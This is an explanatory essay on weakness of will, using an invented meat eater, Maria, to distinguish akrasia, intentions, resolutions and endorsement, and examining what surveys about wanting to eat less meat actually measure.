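# Akrasia, second-order desires and people who want to eat less meat

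## Wanting to eat less meat and eating it anyway

Philosophers call it akrasia when someone acts freely and intentionally against their own judgement of what it would be best to do. Translators often render the Greek word as "weakness of will", and philosophers have argued about it since Plato, whose Socrates denied that anyone acts this way. Many of the standard examples involve food, and meat has become one of them because many people say they want to eat less of it but go on eating as much as before. Aaltola (2019), in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore’s Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, points to Sweden, where many people said they were willing to cut down while the country's meat consumption peaked. However, national totals do not show how much meat those people ate or what they meant when they said they were willing.

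In an invented case, Maria eats meat at ten of her fourteen lunches and dinners each week, and says she wants to eat less of it. A year later she still eats it at ten. Nobody makes her do it, and there is always a dish without meat on the menu.

At least six explanations fit these facts. Maria may order the burger while thinking that the lentils would be the better choice, all things considered. She may have resolved to resist the smell of the grill and then given in. Her wish to eat "less" meat, with no number or date, may have been too vague for any particular meal to break it. She may have reconsidered in March and decided that ten is fine. Her wish may be to stop craving meat, though she still craves it. Or she may have said it only because a friend would approve, without ever holding the view herself.

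These can happen together. Maria might give in to the grill in February and only then persuade herself that ten is fine. But they are distinct, and only some of them involve weakness.

### What "want" can mean

Much of the difficulty comes from the ambiguity of "want." Someone who says "I want to eat less meat" may be expressing a craving, a judgment, a plan or politeness, and philosophers have separate terms for most of these.

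A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as Maria's desire for a burger at one o'clock or her desire to have the lentils. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as Maria's wish that burgers would stop tempting her. Harry Frankfurt, who made the distinction famous, thought that having second-order desires distinguishes persons from other animals. The wish to eat less meat can seem second-order because it sounds more reflective, but it is usually first-order, since eating less is something one does. It is second-order if Maria actually wants a different appetite.

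Maria's better judgement is her own verdict, all things considered, on which of her options is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that a "better judgement" is a judgement about which option is better, and that it may be a poor one. It must still be an overall verdict. The same entry describes a man called Jimmy who takes chocolate mousse over dry cereal while agreeing that the cereal is healthier. His choice is not puzzling, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Similarly, if Maria grants that lentils are healthier and cheaper but still thinks a burger is the best lunch on balance, she is eating as she judges she should when she orders the burger. She is akratic only if she thinks the lentils are better on balance and orders the burger anyway. Donald Davidson set out in 1970 to explain how that is possible.

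The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention from a person's strongest desire because an intention involves commitment. Maria can want to eat less meat for years and still reconsider at every lunch whether to do it. Once she intends to, she treats that question as settled and plans how to do it, such as what to buy on Saturday and which canteen counter to walk past. She can intend to eat less meat before she has begun, as a reviewer can intend to review a book she has not yet opened. But if Maria goes a whole year without planning one meal differently, it is fair to doubt that she ever formed the intention.

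A resolution is an intention that a person forms in order to withstand a temptation she expects. Maria makes one if she decides on Sunday to eat no meat at work that week because she knows the smell of the canteen will tempt her. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that when ordinary people talk about weak will, they mean broken resolutions rather than akrasia. Maria is akratic only if eating a burger conflicts with what she judges best at the moment she eats it. If she judged in January that she should not eat meat but has changed her mind by June, eating a burger in June is not akratic. She can still break a January resolution by eating it, provided that she was moved by the temptation she foresaw and not by a good reason to reconsider.

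"Endorsement" is the loosest of these words. To endorse a desire is to stand behind it on reflection, and Maria can do that by judging that eating less meat is best, by resolving to eat less, or by wanting her taste for lentils to grow stronger. She can do one of these without the others. Many people probably judge that they should eat less meat but never resolve to do so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weakness of will describes the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's account of saying what sounds good. People sometimes use "ought" in what Hare called an "inverted-commas" sense, so that "I ought to eat less meat" means only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so. If Maria talks this way, she is describing other people's values, and her lunch doesn't conflict with anything she believes.

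All of these terms concern Maria's mental states. A revealed preference, by contrast, is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. On that definition, Maria prefers meat at ten meals and something else at four, and it makes no sense to ask whether she *really* prefers meat. Most economists have not gone that far, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind. They now mostly seem to treat a preference as a ranking in a person's mind, so a person's choices might not reflect it.

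### Flexitarians and reducetarians

Journalists, pollsters and food researchers have their own words for people who eat less meat than others do, or would like to. The best known is "flexitarian", a blend of "flexible" and "vegetarian", for someone whose diet is mainly but not strictly vegetarian. The word is American, and the earliest example in Word Histories' *‘flexitarian’* (2021) is a 1981 newspaper listing for a class in "Flexitarian Cooking" in Bellingham, Washington, which does not explain the term. By 1992 a café owner in Austin, Texas, was using it for a mostly vegetarian menu that offered grilled chicken on any salad. A 1998 food-trends newsletter applied it to people who decide whether to eat meat by mood rather than for health or philosophical reasons. Such people could hardly be akratic about meat, because they have no judgement about eating it to act against. Members of the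 American Dialect Society voted "flexitarian" the most useful word of 2003 and defined it as "a vegetarian who occasionally eats meat".

Maria is no such thing. She also wouldn't fit the description that the polling company YouGov gives its British respondents, "mainly vegetarian, but occasionally eat meat or fish", which is quoted in Our World in Data's *What share of people say they are vegetarian, vegan, or flexitarian?* (2022). Yet some researchers would count her as a flexitarian. Wendler, Sundet and Volden (2026), in *Who are we talking about when we talk about flexitarians?*, found that the field has no agreed definition and that studies often include frequent meat eaters. Faunalytics' summary of their review, *What Does The Term "Flexitarian" Really Mean?*, gives examples. Some studies count anyone who skips meat at one meal a week, and Maria skips it at four. Others count anyone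 who claims to be cutting down, even if they aren't. With definitions that different, estimates of the flexitarian share range from 11% to 66%.

*Vegetarianísh*, a 2025 review of 86 studies of diets low in animal products, found few numerical definitions of such diets. It took a limit from some of the studies of less than one serving of meat or poultry a week, which Maria would normally exceed by Monday evening.

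"Reducetarian" is a newer word than "flexitarian", and its inventors meant it for people more like her. According to Time, Brian Kateman had nearly stopped eating meat when, in 2014, his friend Tyler Alterman saw him with a chicken salad and asked whether he wasn't a vegetarian. They then came up with the word together. Word Spy's *reducetarian* credits Kateman alone and gives a tweet of 13 June 2014 as the earliest use. Kateman objected that "flexitarian" describes a fixed diet and doesn't encourage anyone to cut down further. He also thought that labels like "mostly vegetarian" were too demanding for most people. Somebody who goes from 200 pounds of meat a year to 180 is a reducetarian in his sense but eats far too much meat to be a flexitarian. The Reducetarian Foundation likewise distinguishes flexitarians, who eat mainly plants, from reducetarians, who gradually cut down relative to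 their own diet.

Maria may or may not qualify as a reducetarian. Word Spy defines a reducetarian as a person who purposefully reduces the meat in her diet, and Maria hasn't reduced hers. But Kateman told Time that the word primarily describes someone who eats too many animal products and "made a decision to cut back", and by that description a decision might be enough. The plainer term "meat reducer" is safer if it means a person who eats meat and intends to eat less of it, whether or not she succeeds. If Maria's "want" was an intention, she is a meat reducer for as long as she keeps that intention.

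### How this differs from the meat paradox

Maria's situation sounds very close to what psychologists call the meat paradox, which is that people care about animals and also eat them. Aaltola surveys the usual explanations, of which the most common is cognitive dissonance. A person believes that the wellbeing of animals matters, and also that it is all right to eat animals that fared badly, and keeps the two beliefs apart. Dissociation makes this easier, because people stop connecting the meat with a living creature, and sellers help by leaving out the heads, hair and blood. Some people also avoid information about farms or about what animals can think and feel; in one study that Aaltola cites, 27–28% did so. Appeals to taste and tradition have a similar effect, and people hold off empathy with pigs and cows because it becomes uncomfortable.

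Nearly all of these are ways of not facing a conflict, and a person can use them all her life without wanting to change what she eats. Suppose Maria has a brother who loves his dog, can't bear to watch slaughterhouse footage, eats bacon every morning and intends to keep doing so. He is a clear example of the meat paradox, but he isn't failing to do what he intended, because he never intended to eat differently. Maria has at least said that she wants to, so in her case we can ask what became of that.

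Her reasons may have nothing to do with animals, either. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*, a 2026 paper on UK adults, draws on earlier research in which both meat reducers and flexitarians name health as a major motive, though flexitarians are also more likely than ordinary omnivores to give ethical motives. AHDB's *Flexitarian eating explained* (2026) attributes British flexitarians' choices to cost, health and quality. AHDB is a levy board for British farming and has an interest in how people see meat, so its omission of concern for animals should be treated with some caution. Still, Maria could plausibly be worried about her cholesterol or her grocery bill, and she could be fully akratic about burgers without ever thinking about animals.

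Aaltola uses a narrower term, omnivore's akrasia, for judging that eating certain animal products is wrong and eating them anyway, though alternatives are available. The judgement must be the person's own, so someone who objects only to factory-farmed meat can be akratic only about eating factory-farmed meat. Aaltola distinguishes this from the meat paradox, in which the eater may be going against only a feeling, such as a love of animals, whereas in omnivore's akrasia she goes against her reason. Aaltola grants that many meat eaters are in neither state, because they think what they do is right.

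The difference has practical consequences. Studies that Aaltola cites suggest that people find meat less appealing when something reminds them of the animal it came from, so the natural remedy for the paradox is to put such reminders in shops and on menus. The reminders might put Maria off her burger too, but they would not show whether she had been acting against her judgement, and they would be a strange way to help her if her worry is cholesterol.

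### What an AI system would make of Maria

Suppose a food-delivery company uses an AI system to work out what Maria values and choose which dishes to show her. Over 52 weeks, she orders all 728 of her lunches and dinners through the app, 520 of them with meat. If the system learns only from her orders and follows Samuelson in treating choice as preference, it will infer that she values meat and show her more of it. If it learns only from her remark that she wants to eat less meat, it will infer the opposite and stop showing her burgers.

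More orders of the same kind would not show which account of Maria is right. Her record of 728 entries could be the same whether she repeatedly acted against her judgement at lunch or decided in March that ten is fine. But what she would want from the app depends on which is true. If she still thinks the lentils are better, she might be glad to find them at the top of the page. If she thought it over and changed her mind, she would find them a nuisance there, and might reasonably resent being held to something she no longer believes. If her wish was too vague for her to have acted against it, somebody would first have to ask her how much less meat she had in mind. If she wants a different appetite, hiding the burgers may leave her craving unchanged. And if she was only saying what sounds good, an app based on what she said would be planning her meals around her friend's values.

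The ten meals may also have different explanations, although the order history shows them all only as meals with meat. Tuesday's burger may be a lapse, a meal at which Maria acts against a judgement or resolution she still holds, while Sunday's roast with her parents may be a meal she would defend to anyone.

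## How many people want to eat less meat, and what surveys mean by it

Whether Maria counts as someone who wants to eat less meat depends on how a pollster asks her. In August 2025 the research company Savanta surveyed 1,733 people in the UK for Eating Better's *Public attitudes survey 2025* (2025), and 66% were open to eating less meat. Only 22% said they were eating less than a year earlier. If Savanta put both questions to everyone, at least 44% were, like Maria, open to eating less but not doing it.

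Eating Better is an alliance of 70 organisations that wants people to eat more plants and "less and better" meat. It commissioned the survey with the Food Foundation, which is campaigning to get people to eat more beans. Campaigners pay for many of the surveys on this subject. This can affect which question people are asked and which answer makes the headline, but it isn't a reason to discard the results.

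Other pollsters have used wordings that fall between "open to" and "eating less". *Grains of Truth 2025* (2026) reports on 31,960 people in 33 markets. The polling company GlobeScan runs the survey with EAT, which promotes a mostly plant-based "Planetary Health Diet". For *Earth Day 2022* (2022), the polling company Ipsos asked 23,577 people in 31 countries what they were likely to do about climate change within a year. In the US, the Sentience Institute has asked people since 2017 whether they are trying to eat fewer animal products. Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020* describes the institute as a nonprofit that wants to expand our "moral circle", the set of beings we consider worthy of moral concern.

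| What people say | Wording | Where, when and how many | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are open to eating less meat | "open to the idea of reducing their meat consumption" (Eating Better's paraphrase) | UK, August 2025, 1,733 people | 66% (39% yes, 27% maybe) |
| They would eat more plants | "I would eat more plant-based foods" (EAT) | 33 markets, July and August 2025, 31,960 adults | 78% (35% strongly agree, 43% somewhat) |
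| They are likely to eat less meat within a year | "Eating less meat, or replacing the meat in some meals", for example with beans (Ipsos) | 31 countries, February and March 2022, 23,577 adults | 44% |
| They are trying now | "I am currently trying to consume fewer animal-based foods" and "more plant-based foods" (Sentience Institute) | US, 2017, first of six waves with 7,165 people in all | 54% of those with an opinion |
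| They have cut down | "eating less meat than they were a year ago" (Eating Better's paraphrase) | UK, August 2025, 1,733 people | 22% |

The shares don't fall steadily as the wording gets stronger. More people said they were trying than said they were likely to cut down within a year, which is odd, because someone who is trying would normally expect some success. The surveys cover different countries, but the same is true within the US, where 54% said in 2017 that they were trying. Only 27% told Ipsos in 2020 that they were likely to cut down (*Earth Day 2020*, 2020), and 33% did in 2022.

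The gap between the Sentience Institute and Ipsos results probably reflects differences in the surveys rather than Americans giving up on eating less meat between them. The Sentience Institute's statement covers eating less meat, dairy and eggs, and eating more fruit, grains, beans or vegetables. The institute left out people who had no opinion. Ipsos asked only about meat, presented cutting down as a way to limit climate change, and kept undecided people in the total. These differences seem to matter more than whether the survey used the word "trying" or "likely".

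### What each answer commits a person to

People can be open to eating less meat and never do it, and 27% of respondents to Eating Better's survey said only "maybe". The survey's best-known result is that most respondents guessed that fewer than 40% of the population were open to eating less. Eating Better's director concluded in *Public are willing to reduce meat consumption, but perception gap remains* (2025) that many people feel alone in their wish to eat less meat. But 39% of respondents gave a plain yes, so the guess was too low only if "maybe" also counts as being open.

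"Willing" is about as weak as "open". Green Queen's *62% of Americans Willing to Reduce Meat Consumption* reports a Harris Poll of over 2,000 people for the campaign group Humane World for Animals. Such wording can draw agreement from almost everyone, as it did in an older survey of 1,043 American adults described in VegNews' *94 Percent of Americans Are Willing to Eat More Plant-Based Foods*. An answer that 94% of people give is little help in predicting which of them will change anything.

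GlobeScan's *Grains of Truth 2024 Report* (2025) found that 68% of people in 31 countries want to eat more plant-based foods. They could do that without eating less meat, for example by having lentils next to a burger. The 2025 wording, "I would eat more plant-based foods", also leaves out the condition. People might mean that they would if these foods were cheaper or tasted better. Both are plausible, since Faunalytics' *Why Aren’t Plant-Based Diets More Widespread?* reports that 42% of the 2024 respondents named price as a barrier and 35% named flavour. Someone who buys beef but would buy lentil burgers if they were half the price isn't acting against her judgement.

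The share can be much lower when pollsters ask whether people want to eat less meat. Plant Based News' *Over 25% Of Brits Want To Reduce Meat Intake, Says New Study* covers a YouGov survey released with the Vegetarian Society. Its figure is far below the 66% of people in the UK who were open to eating less meat, but the two surveys also differ in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the word "want".

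Ipsos asked people how likely they were to eat less meat, so their answers were predictions. People can predict that they will do something without intending to do it. Maria might expect to eat less beef next year only because it is getting expensive. In *Will people cut down the amount of meat they eat*, Ipsos' experts on Mexico and Canada said that if people there cut down, it would be more because of prices than the climate.

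"Trying" is a better word, because trying to eat less meat implies intending to. Of the people in these surveys, those who say they are trying are the closest to meat reducers. The word also makes a large difference to the results when a pollster offers it next to a weaker one. In a Canadian poll that Humane World for Animals publicised, 54% were interested in eating more plant-based foods or working on it, but only 24% were "actively trying".

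Reporters sometimes confuse people who say they are eating less meat with people who are trying to. ProVeg, a group that promotes plant-based food, surveyed 7,500 people in ten countries with the universities of Copenhagen and Ghent. According to its *Most Europeans are reducing their meat consumption, EU-funded survey finds*, 51% of meat eaters "claim to be reducing" their yearly meat intake. Plant Based News reported this as 51% of everyone surveyed "actively trying to eat less meat". Some people who claim to be reducing may eat less than they used to without any effort, and some who are trying may not have reduced at all.

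To find akrasia, we would need to know people's better judgement, and none of the questions so far measures it. One statement in the American survey comes fairly close. It says that people should consume fewer animal-based foods and more plant-based ones. In 2017, 66.9% of those with an opinion agreed, about 13 points more than said they were trying to do so. So a minority of Americans, possibly a large one, thought people should do this but weren't trying to do it themselves. Some of them may be akratic. Others may have meant people who eat more meat than they do, or may have used "should" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what people in general would say.

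Some researchers ask only about the next four weeks, so that respondents think about meals they can foresee. The strongest wording asks whether people have already cut down, but unlike a question about openness, it doesn't measure what they want. People who eat less meat than a year ago may have wanted to, but they may also have lost their job or moved in with a vegetarian. In Eating Better's survey, 26% of people in households earning under £30,000 were eating less meat and 9% were eating more, while in households earning over £60,000 both shares were 15%. Eating Better suggests that cost may have played a part but says it can't be certain.

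### What inflates the answers

Some survey respondents agree with whatever statement they are given. This agreement bias could have inflated EAT's figure of 78%, because respondents could only agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat. They saw six statements about food, and at least 72% agreed with each one. All six may have been popular, but agreement bias could also produce this result.

Researchers can check whether people are just agreeing with every statement by including two that contradict each other. Our World in Data's *Dietary choices and meat-eating* (2026) lists the American survey's statements, including one that people should eat fewer plant-based foods and more animal-based ones. Anyone who agrees with both that and its opposite is probably just agreeing. Ipsos' question is less prone to this problem, since people rated how likely they were to do each of ten things, and their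 ratings differed from one thing to another. 58% thought they would avoid heavily packaged products, while 44% thought they would eat less meat and 35% thought that unlikely.

People also tend to give answers that make them look good. Faunalytics found some evidence of this for diets: far more American adults call themselves vegetarian than report a vegetarian diet when researchers ask what they actually ate. Some of these people may just have a loose idea of what a vegetarian is. Eating less meat also may not look good to everyone. Most of Eating Better's respondents thought that most people weren't open to it, and people who believe that have less reason to pretend. This bias is probably a bigger problem among people whose friends approve of eating less meat, as Maria's friend might.

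The broad meaning of "less" may raise the numbers more than either bias does. Maria eats 520 meals with meat a year. If she replaced the meat in two of them with beans, she would have done what Ipsos asked about but cut her meat meals by only 0.4%. She could reasonably tell Ipsos that this was likely even if she had no plan to change how she eats.

People may also mean different things by "meat". In Eating Better's survey, 30% of people had cut down on lamb and 29% on processed meat, but 26% were eating more fresh chicken. Green Queen's *A Quarter of Americans Are Limiting Meat* reports that those who limit meat are cutting back only on red meat, and that 86% of them eat poultry every week. In a survey covered by Sentient Media, 32% of Americans said they were eating less red meat, while more than a quarter said they were eating more chicken. Someone who replaces beef with the same weight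 of chicken may therefore tell a pollster that she eats less meat.

Ipsos set a time limit of a year, but none of the questions in the table names an amount. Fewer people would probably agree if they did. GlobeScan's *Personal Benefits Drive Dietary Choices while Planetary Impact Is Secondary* (2026) notes that support is weaker for specific changes than for general ones, and even its specific changes, such as eating more plant-based foods, are quite vague. A pollster would learn much more if Maria said she would go from ten meat meals a week to seven by Christmas.

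International averages can mislead because some national samples are unrepresentative. In 2020 Ipsos found that 41% of respondents across 29 countries said they were likely to eat less meat, with the highest shares in China, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Peru and Mexico. Ipsos says that its online respondents in all five are more urban, more educated and richer than the general population. The lowest share, 23%, came from Japan, where the sample was nationally representative. So 41% is not a good estimate for the population of those 29 countries, although the figures for Britain (35%) and the US (27%) don't have this problem.

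### Whether the wish is growing

The longest comparison comes from Ipsos, which asked people in twelve countries nearly the same question four times. The share who said they were likely to eat less meat rose slightly, from 38% in both 2014 and 2020 to 39% in 2021 and 42% in 2022.

The trend since 2022 is less clear. Eating Better's figure for people open to eating less meat rose from 61% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, but only 563 of the 1,733 respondents were from England, where more than four in five people in the UK live. If Savanta weighted the answers to match the population, the survey is about as precise as one of 800 people, with a margin of error of about three points. A five-point rise between two surveys of that precision is only just more than chance could easily produce.

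EAT's figure rose from 68% in 2024 to 78% in 2025, but "would eat" and "want to eat" may be different questions, so the rise may not reflect a change of mind. GlobeScan found that the share of people who reported eating plant-based foods regularly fell from 23% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. Faunalytics reports that the share who prefer real meat to plant-based alternatives rose from 58% in 2020 to 66% in 2024.

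*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) found no significant change between 2017 and 2020 in US opposition to animal farming or support for alternatives to animal products, and the Sentience Institute found the same for 2017 to 2021. The institute repeated the survey in 2023 and 2025. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) contains the answers from all six waves, which makes it possible to track the "trying" question over eight years.

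Fewer people may now want to eat less meat for the sake of the climate. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) finds that in all 26 countries it compares, fewer people agreed in 2026 than in 2021 that they will be failing future generations if individuals like them don't act on climate change. The falls range from 7 to 29 points. EDF's *Obs'COP 24, what can we learn from this international climate survey?* reports on a 30-country survey that Ipsos ran for the French energy company. It also describes people as less and less willing to change how they live, because they feel they already do their share. Neither result is about meat, and people who lose interest in the climate may still want to eat less meat for other reasons, such as their cholesterol. The wish to eat less meat probably grew slightly up to 2022, and there seems to be no clear evidence of a trend since then.

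Official figures for how much meat a country buys or produces are a poor check on these survey results, because they measure kilograms of meat rather than the number of people who cut down. Aaltola makes this kind of comparison when she sets Swedes' willingness to cut down beside Sweden's record consumption. Suppose 100 people change as Eating Better's respondents said they had, so that 22 eat less meat and 10 eat more. If each of the 22 cuts 100 grams a week and each of the 10 adds 300 grams, the group eats 800 grams more per week, although more than twice as many people cut down as increased.

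Survey answers and sales figures can also diverge because the population grows, or because people replace lamb with the same weight of chicken. Supply figures usually include meat that shops and households throw away. Our World in Data points out that sales data describe a country as a whole and can't show how people within it differ. So rising sales wouldn't prove that the people who said they were cutting down had lied or failed. A study would have to record what people intend to eat and then what those same people eat.

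### The reasons people give

People who eat less meat most often say they do it for their health. Faunalytics reports that in the 2024 survey by EAT and GlobeScan, 41% named health as their reason, 17% money and 15% animal welfare. Health also came first in ProVeg's survey, with 47%, though ProVeg would presumably have been happy to find more concern for animals. Plant Based News reports that 29% in the same survey named animal welfare and 26% the environment.

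Eating Better found a different order in the UK, where 36% named the conditions in which animals are reared, 31% named saving money, 30% named concerns about where meat comes from and only 19% named health. Health may rank low partly because more British meat eaters thought that eating less meat would harm their health (30%) than thought it would help (26%). The order probably also reflects the fact that Eating Better asked about possible motives, which people can name without planning to eat less. Its summary states that health "fell sharply" as a motive since 2024, but the figures don't support that claim. Eating Better explained in a correction of March 2026 that the 2024 and 2025 figures came from different groups of respondents and were not directly comparable.

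Animals also came first, narrowly, in a YouGov survey presented by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, with 59% against 55% for the environment and 54% for health. The respondents had already agreed that meat eating needed to fall, and were explaining why. People can believe that the world should eat less meat because of how farms treat animals, but eat less of it themselves because of their blood pressure.

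For most people, eating less meat seems to be a means to something else. When EAT asked people to choose up to five benefits of its Planetary Health Diet that mattered most, 37% chose a lower risk of disease, 26% chose slowing climate change, and only 19% chose eating less meat.

So Maria's wish is not by itself evidence that she cares about animals, and we would need to know her reason to tell whether a particular meal goes against it. Suppose she eats chicken instead of a beef burger. She has done what she wanted if she is worried about red meat and her heart. But if she is worried about animals, she may have made things worse, because a chicken yields far less meat than a cow, so feeding her takes many more chickens than cows.

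## Acting against one's better judgement

Suppose Maria wants to eat less meat because of her cholesterol. She has weighed it against taste, price and the company at lunch, and judges that the lentils would be better. She still thinks so when she orders the burger. Most people would say they have done something like this, but some philosophers have argued that nobody ever has.

### Davidson's definition and his puzzle

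In his 1970 paper on weakness of will, Donald Davidson called such actions "incontinent", an old translation of the Greek word behind "akratic". On his definition, a person acts incontinently if she does something intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered. Maria meets all three conditions.

The definition doesn't mention morality or temptation. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, distinguishes what a person judges morally best from what she judges best in other ways, and cites Davidson's toothbrush example. A tired man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that on balance it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them. He acts akratically even though he is doing the healthy thing.

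Davidson also found two principles about judging and wanting very plausible. The trouble is that they seem to conflict with the existence of incontinent actions, which he took to be certain. Applied to Maria's lunch, the three claims are:

- **P1.** If Maria wants the lentils more than the burger, and believes she is free to order either, then she will order the lentils if she intentionally orders one of them.
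- **P2.** If Maria judges that the lentils would be better, then she wants the lentils more.
- **P3.** People sometimes act incontinently.

P1 and P2 together imply that Maria never intentionally orders the burger while judging the lentils better and believing she could have them. But according to P3, people do act this way.

Davidson answers that P2 and P3 are about different judgements. When Maria deliberates, she first makes judgements that each depend on a particular reason. In light of her cholesterol, the lentils are better, and in light of taste, the burger is. She then judges that the lentils are better in light of everything she considers relevant. This is still a conditional judgement, about what her reasons support. Judging that the lentils are better, with no "in light of" attached, is a further step. Davidson treats that unconditional judgement as an intention to order them.

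The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a detective story. Hercule Poirot can see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, Maria can see that her reasons as a whole favour the lentils without concluding that the lentils are better. As Holton explains it, she then bases her unconditional conclusion on only some of her reasons. The burger is delicious, so she concludes that it is better. If P2 is about unconditional judgements, she now wants the burger more, and by P1 she orders it. Her judgement on all her reasons still favours the lentils, so she acts incontinently, and the three claims no longer conflict.

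On this account Maria doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational. She breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best on the basis of all the available reasons. It resembles the rule that we should believe whatever all our evidence supports. Maria has a reason to eat the burger, but by her own lights it isn't good enough. (Nomy Arpaly replies that her judgement may be what is mistaken.)

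Most philosophers who wrote after Davidson doubt that he solved the problem. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early. When a friend assumes that he must think it best to drink, Sam replies that he isn't that stupid; he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have reached the unconditional conclusion that Davidson says he can't have reached, and the only evidence against this is that he is drinking. But we can drop Davidson's explanation and keep his definition, since Sam does judge that abstaining would be better, all things considered.

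### "If you believed it was that bad, you would stop"

Socrates would have rejected P3. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he claims that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. Holton gives a related argument from the *Meno* that bad things make people miserable, and nobody does what he believes will make him miserable. This argument works better for Maria's concern about cholesterol than for concern about animals. If a burger is bad because the cow lived miserably, someone can know this and still enjoy eating it.

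R. M. Hare reached the same conclusion as Socrates from the meaning of "ought". He thought that "ought" judgements serve to guide conduct, so they have to answer the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me order the lentils", answers it. Accepting such a command sincerely means carrying it out if one can, just as accepting a statement sincerely means believing it. So if Maria could order the lentils and doesn't, she doesn't really judge that she ought to. Hare allowed two explanations of people who seem to act against their judgement. They may be unable to do otherwise, like Medea in the grip of her passions, or they may be using "ought" in the inverted-commas sense, to report other people's values.

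People who argue about meat often make Hare's point in plainer words, saying that if you believed eating meat was that bad, you would stop. This can be persuasive. If Maria's dog-loving brother learned that his bacon was dog meat, he would stop eating it at once, however good it tasted. So when someone condemns factory farming and then eats a factory-farmed burger, she may seem not to mean what she says.

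But the brother would also find dog meat disgusting, and everyone he knows would be horrified to see him eat it, so his reaction doesn't show that a judgement alone can stop people. Someone who judges that she shouldn't eat beef usually doesn't find it disgusting, and the people she knows usually wouldn't disapprove if she ate it. Eating it would be akratic even if she thought only that something else on the menu would be better, and not that eating beef is an atrocity.

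Hare's two explanations don't seem to cover every case either. The philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice cream dessert when there was only one for each diner, and remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Unlike Medea, Maria isn't overpowered by desire. She queues, chooses a relish and pays, and she would probably have ordered the lentils if her doctor had been standing behind her. She may also believe what she says about the lentils when she has nobody to impress. If eating the burger were enough to prove that she doesn't believe it, nothing she says or feels could count as evidence of her belief.

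Hare had a good reply. If judgements had no special connection with action, judging the lentils best and not ordering them would be no stranger than judging a stone the roundest nearby and not picking it up, but it clearly is stranger. Alfred Mele takes a position in between. He thinks people's judgements influence what they want, but that people can want something more strongly than their own assessment of it warrants. This can happen when a reward is close, as when the burger is on the counter and any heart attack is probably decades away. Mele's critics worry that a person with such a want can't resist it and so isn't acting freely. That may be true of some addicts, but it seems much less plausible for someone choosing lunch.

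### Omnivore's akrasia, and four people who eat a burger

Omnivore's akrasia is narrower than this, because Aaltola requires the judgement to rest on the belief that, other things being equal, we shouldn't harm or kill animals for secondary reasons. The person concludes from this belief that eating many, most or all animal products is morally indefensible, but still eats them when she has alternatives.

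Maria, with her cholesterol, meets Davidson's conditions but not Aaltola's. Another person might think that eating a burger is morally indefensible but still the better choice on balance, because morality isn't everything. She would meet Aaltola's conditions as stated but not Davidson's, because she would be doing what she judges best.

Aaltola distinguishes omnivore's akrasia from the meat paradox but doesn't claim that it is the better concept. She thinks psychologists who study the paradox mostly describe value-neutral mental states, such as cognitive dissonance, and that the older philosophers also asked which virtues a person lacked.

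Suppose four people each eat a burger. Pavel sees nothing wrong with eating meat, so he is acting as he thinks best.

Nadia thinks eating meat is wrong, but she is at a motorway service station at midnight and burgers are the only food left. She could choose to go hungry, but she judges that eating a burger is better than having nothing until morning, so she isn't acting against her judgement when she eats one.

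Colin also thinks eating meat is wrong when he sits down in a restaurant with plenty of other dishes. Then he smells the grill. He tells himself that the cow is already dead and that one burger makes no difference, and by the time he orders, he believes this meal is fine. He may be fooling himself. If he had resolved to resist, he may also be weak-willed in Holton's sense. But he isn't akratic, because he no longer judges that he shouldn't order the burger.

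Ruth, sitting opposite him, thinks of the same excuses but doesn't believe them. Only she is akratic, because she orders the burger while judging that she shouldn't.

Colin escapes the charge by talking himself out of his opinion, which may seem unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alison McIntyre's worry that if akrasia is always irrational, people have a perverse incentive to rationalise. She thinks that someone who gives in but stays clear-headed about her reasons has achieved something modest, and is usually more rational than someone who rationalises. This seems right about Ruth, because tomorrow she will still think she should order something else, whereas Colin has an excuse he can use again.

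### Aaltola's four philosophers

Aaltola looks to Plato, Aristotle, Descartes and Spinoza for the causes of omnivore's akrasia and for remedies. None of them had this kind of concern for animals, so she is applying their views to a case they never considered.

She takes from Plato the idea that people measure pleasures and pains badly. They overrate a small pleasure now compared with a large pain later, and when they eat meat they also leave out the animal's pain. The remedy is to measure better and to practise self-control, which requires knowing one's own motives. But someone who measures badly enough comes to believe that the burger is better and is then in Colin's position. This part of Plato therefore explains how people lose their better judgement more than how they act against it.

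Aristotle's account fits Ruth more closely. He describes a man whose passion is strong enough to make him act wrongly but not to make him believe that he ought to. He compares this state to drunkenness and to an illness that comes in fits, like epilepsy. Aaltola's remedy is temperance, which she understands partly as enjoying different things. A person who enjoys watching living animals, and enjoys her own moderation, has other pleasures to weigh against the taste of a steak.

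Descartes blamed akrasia on inattention and a lack of will, and recommended generosity, a readiness to put other people's good before one's own interest. Aaltola extends this to animals and calls it "cross-species generosity". She connects the will with what psychologists call executive functioning, which includes attention, planning and inhibition, and is surprised that hardly anyone has studied its links to the meat paradox.

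Spinoza thought that badly reasoned opinions, picked up from others, stir up misleading emotions and leave people in "bondage", in which they see the better course but are forced to follow the worse. His remedy is to step back and see things as parts of nature as a whole. Aaltola hopes that someone who sees herself as one animal among others would find joy in sparing them. But if Spinoza meant "forced" literally, people in bondage aren't acting freely, so they aren't akratic on the usual definition.

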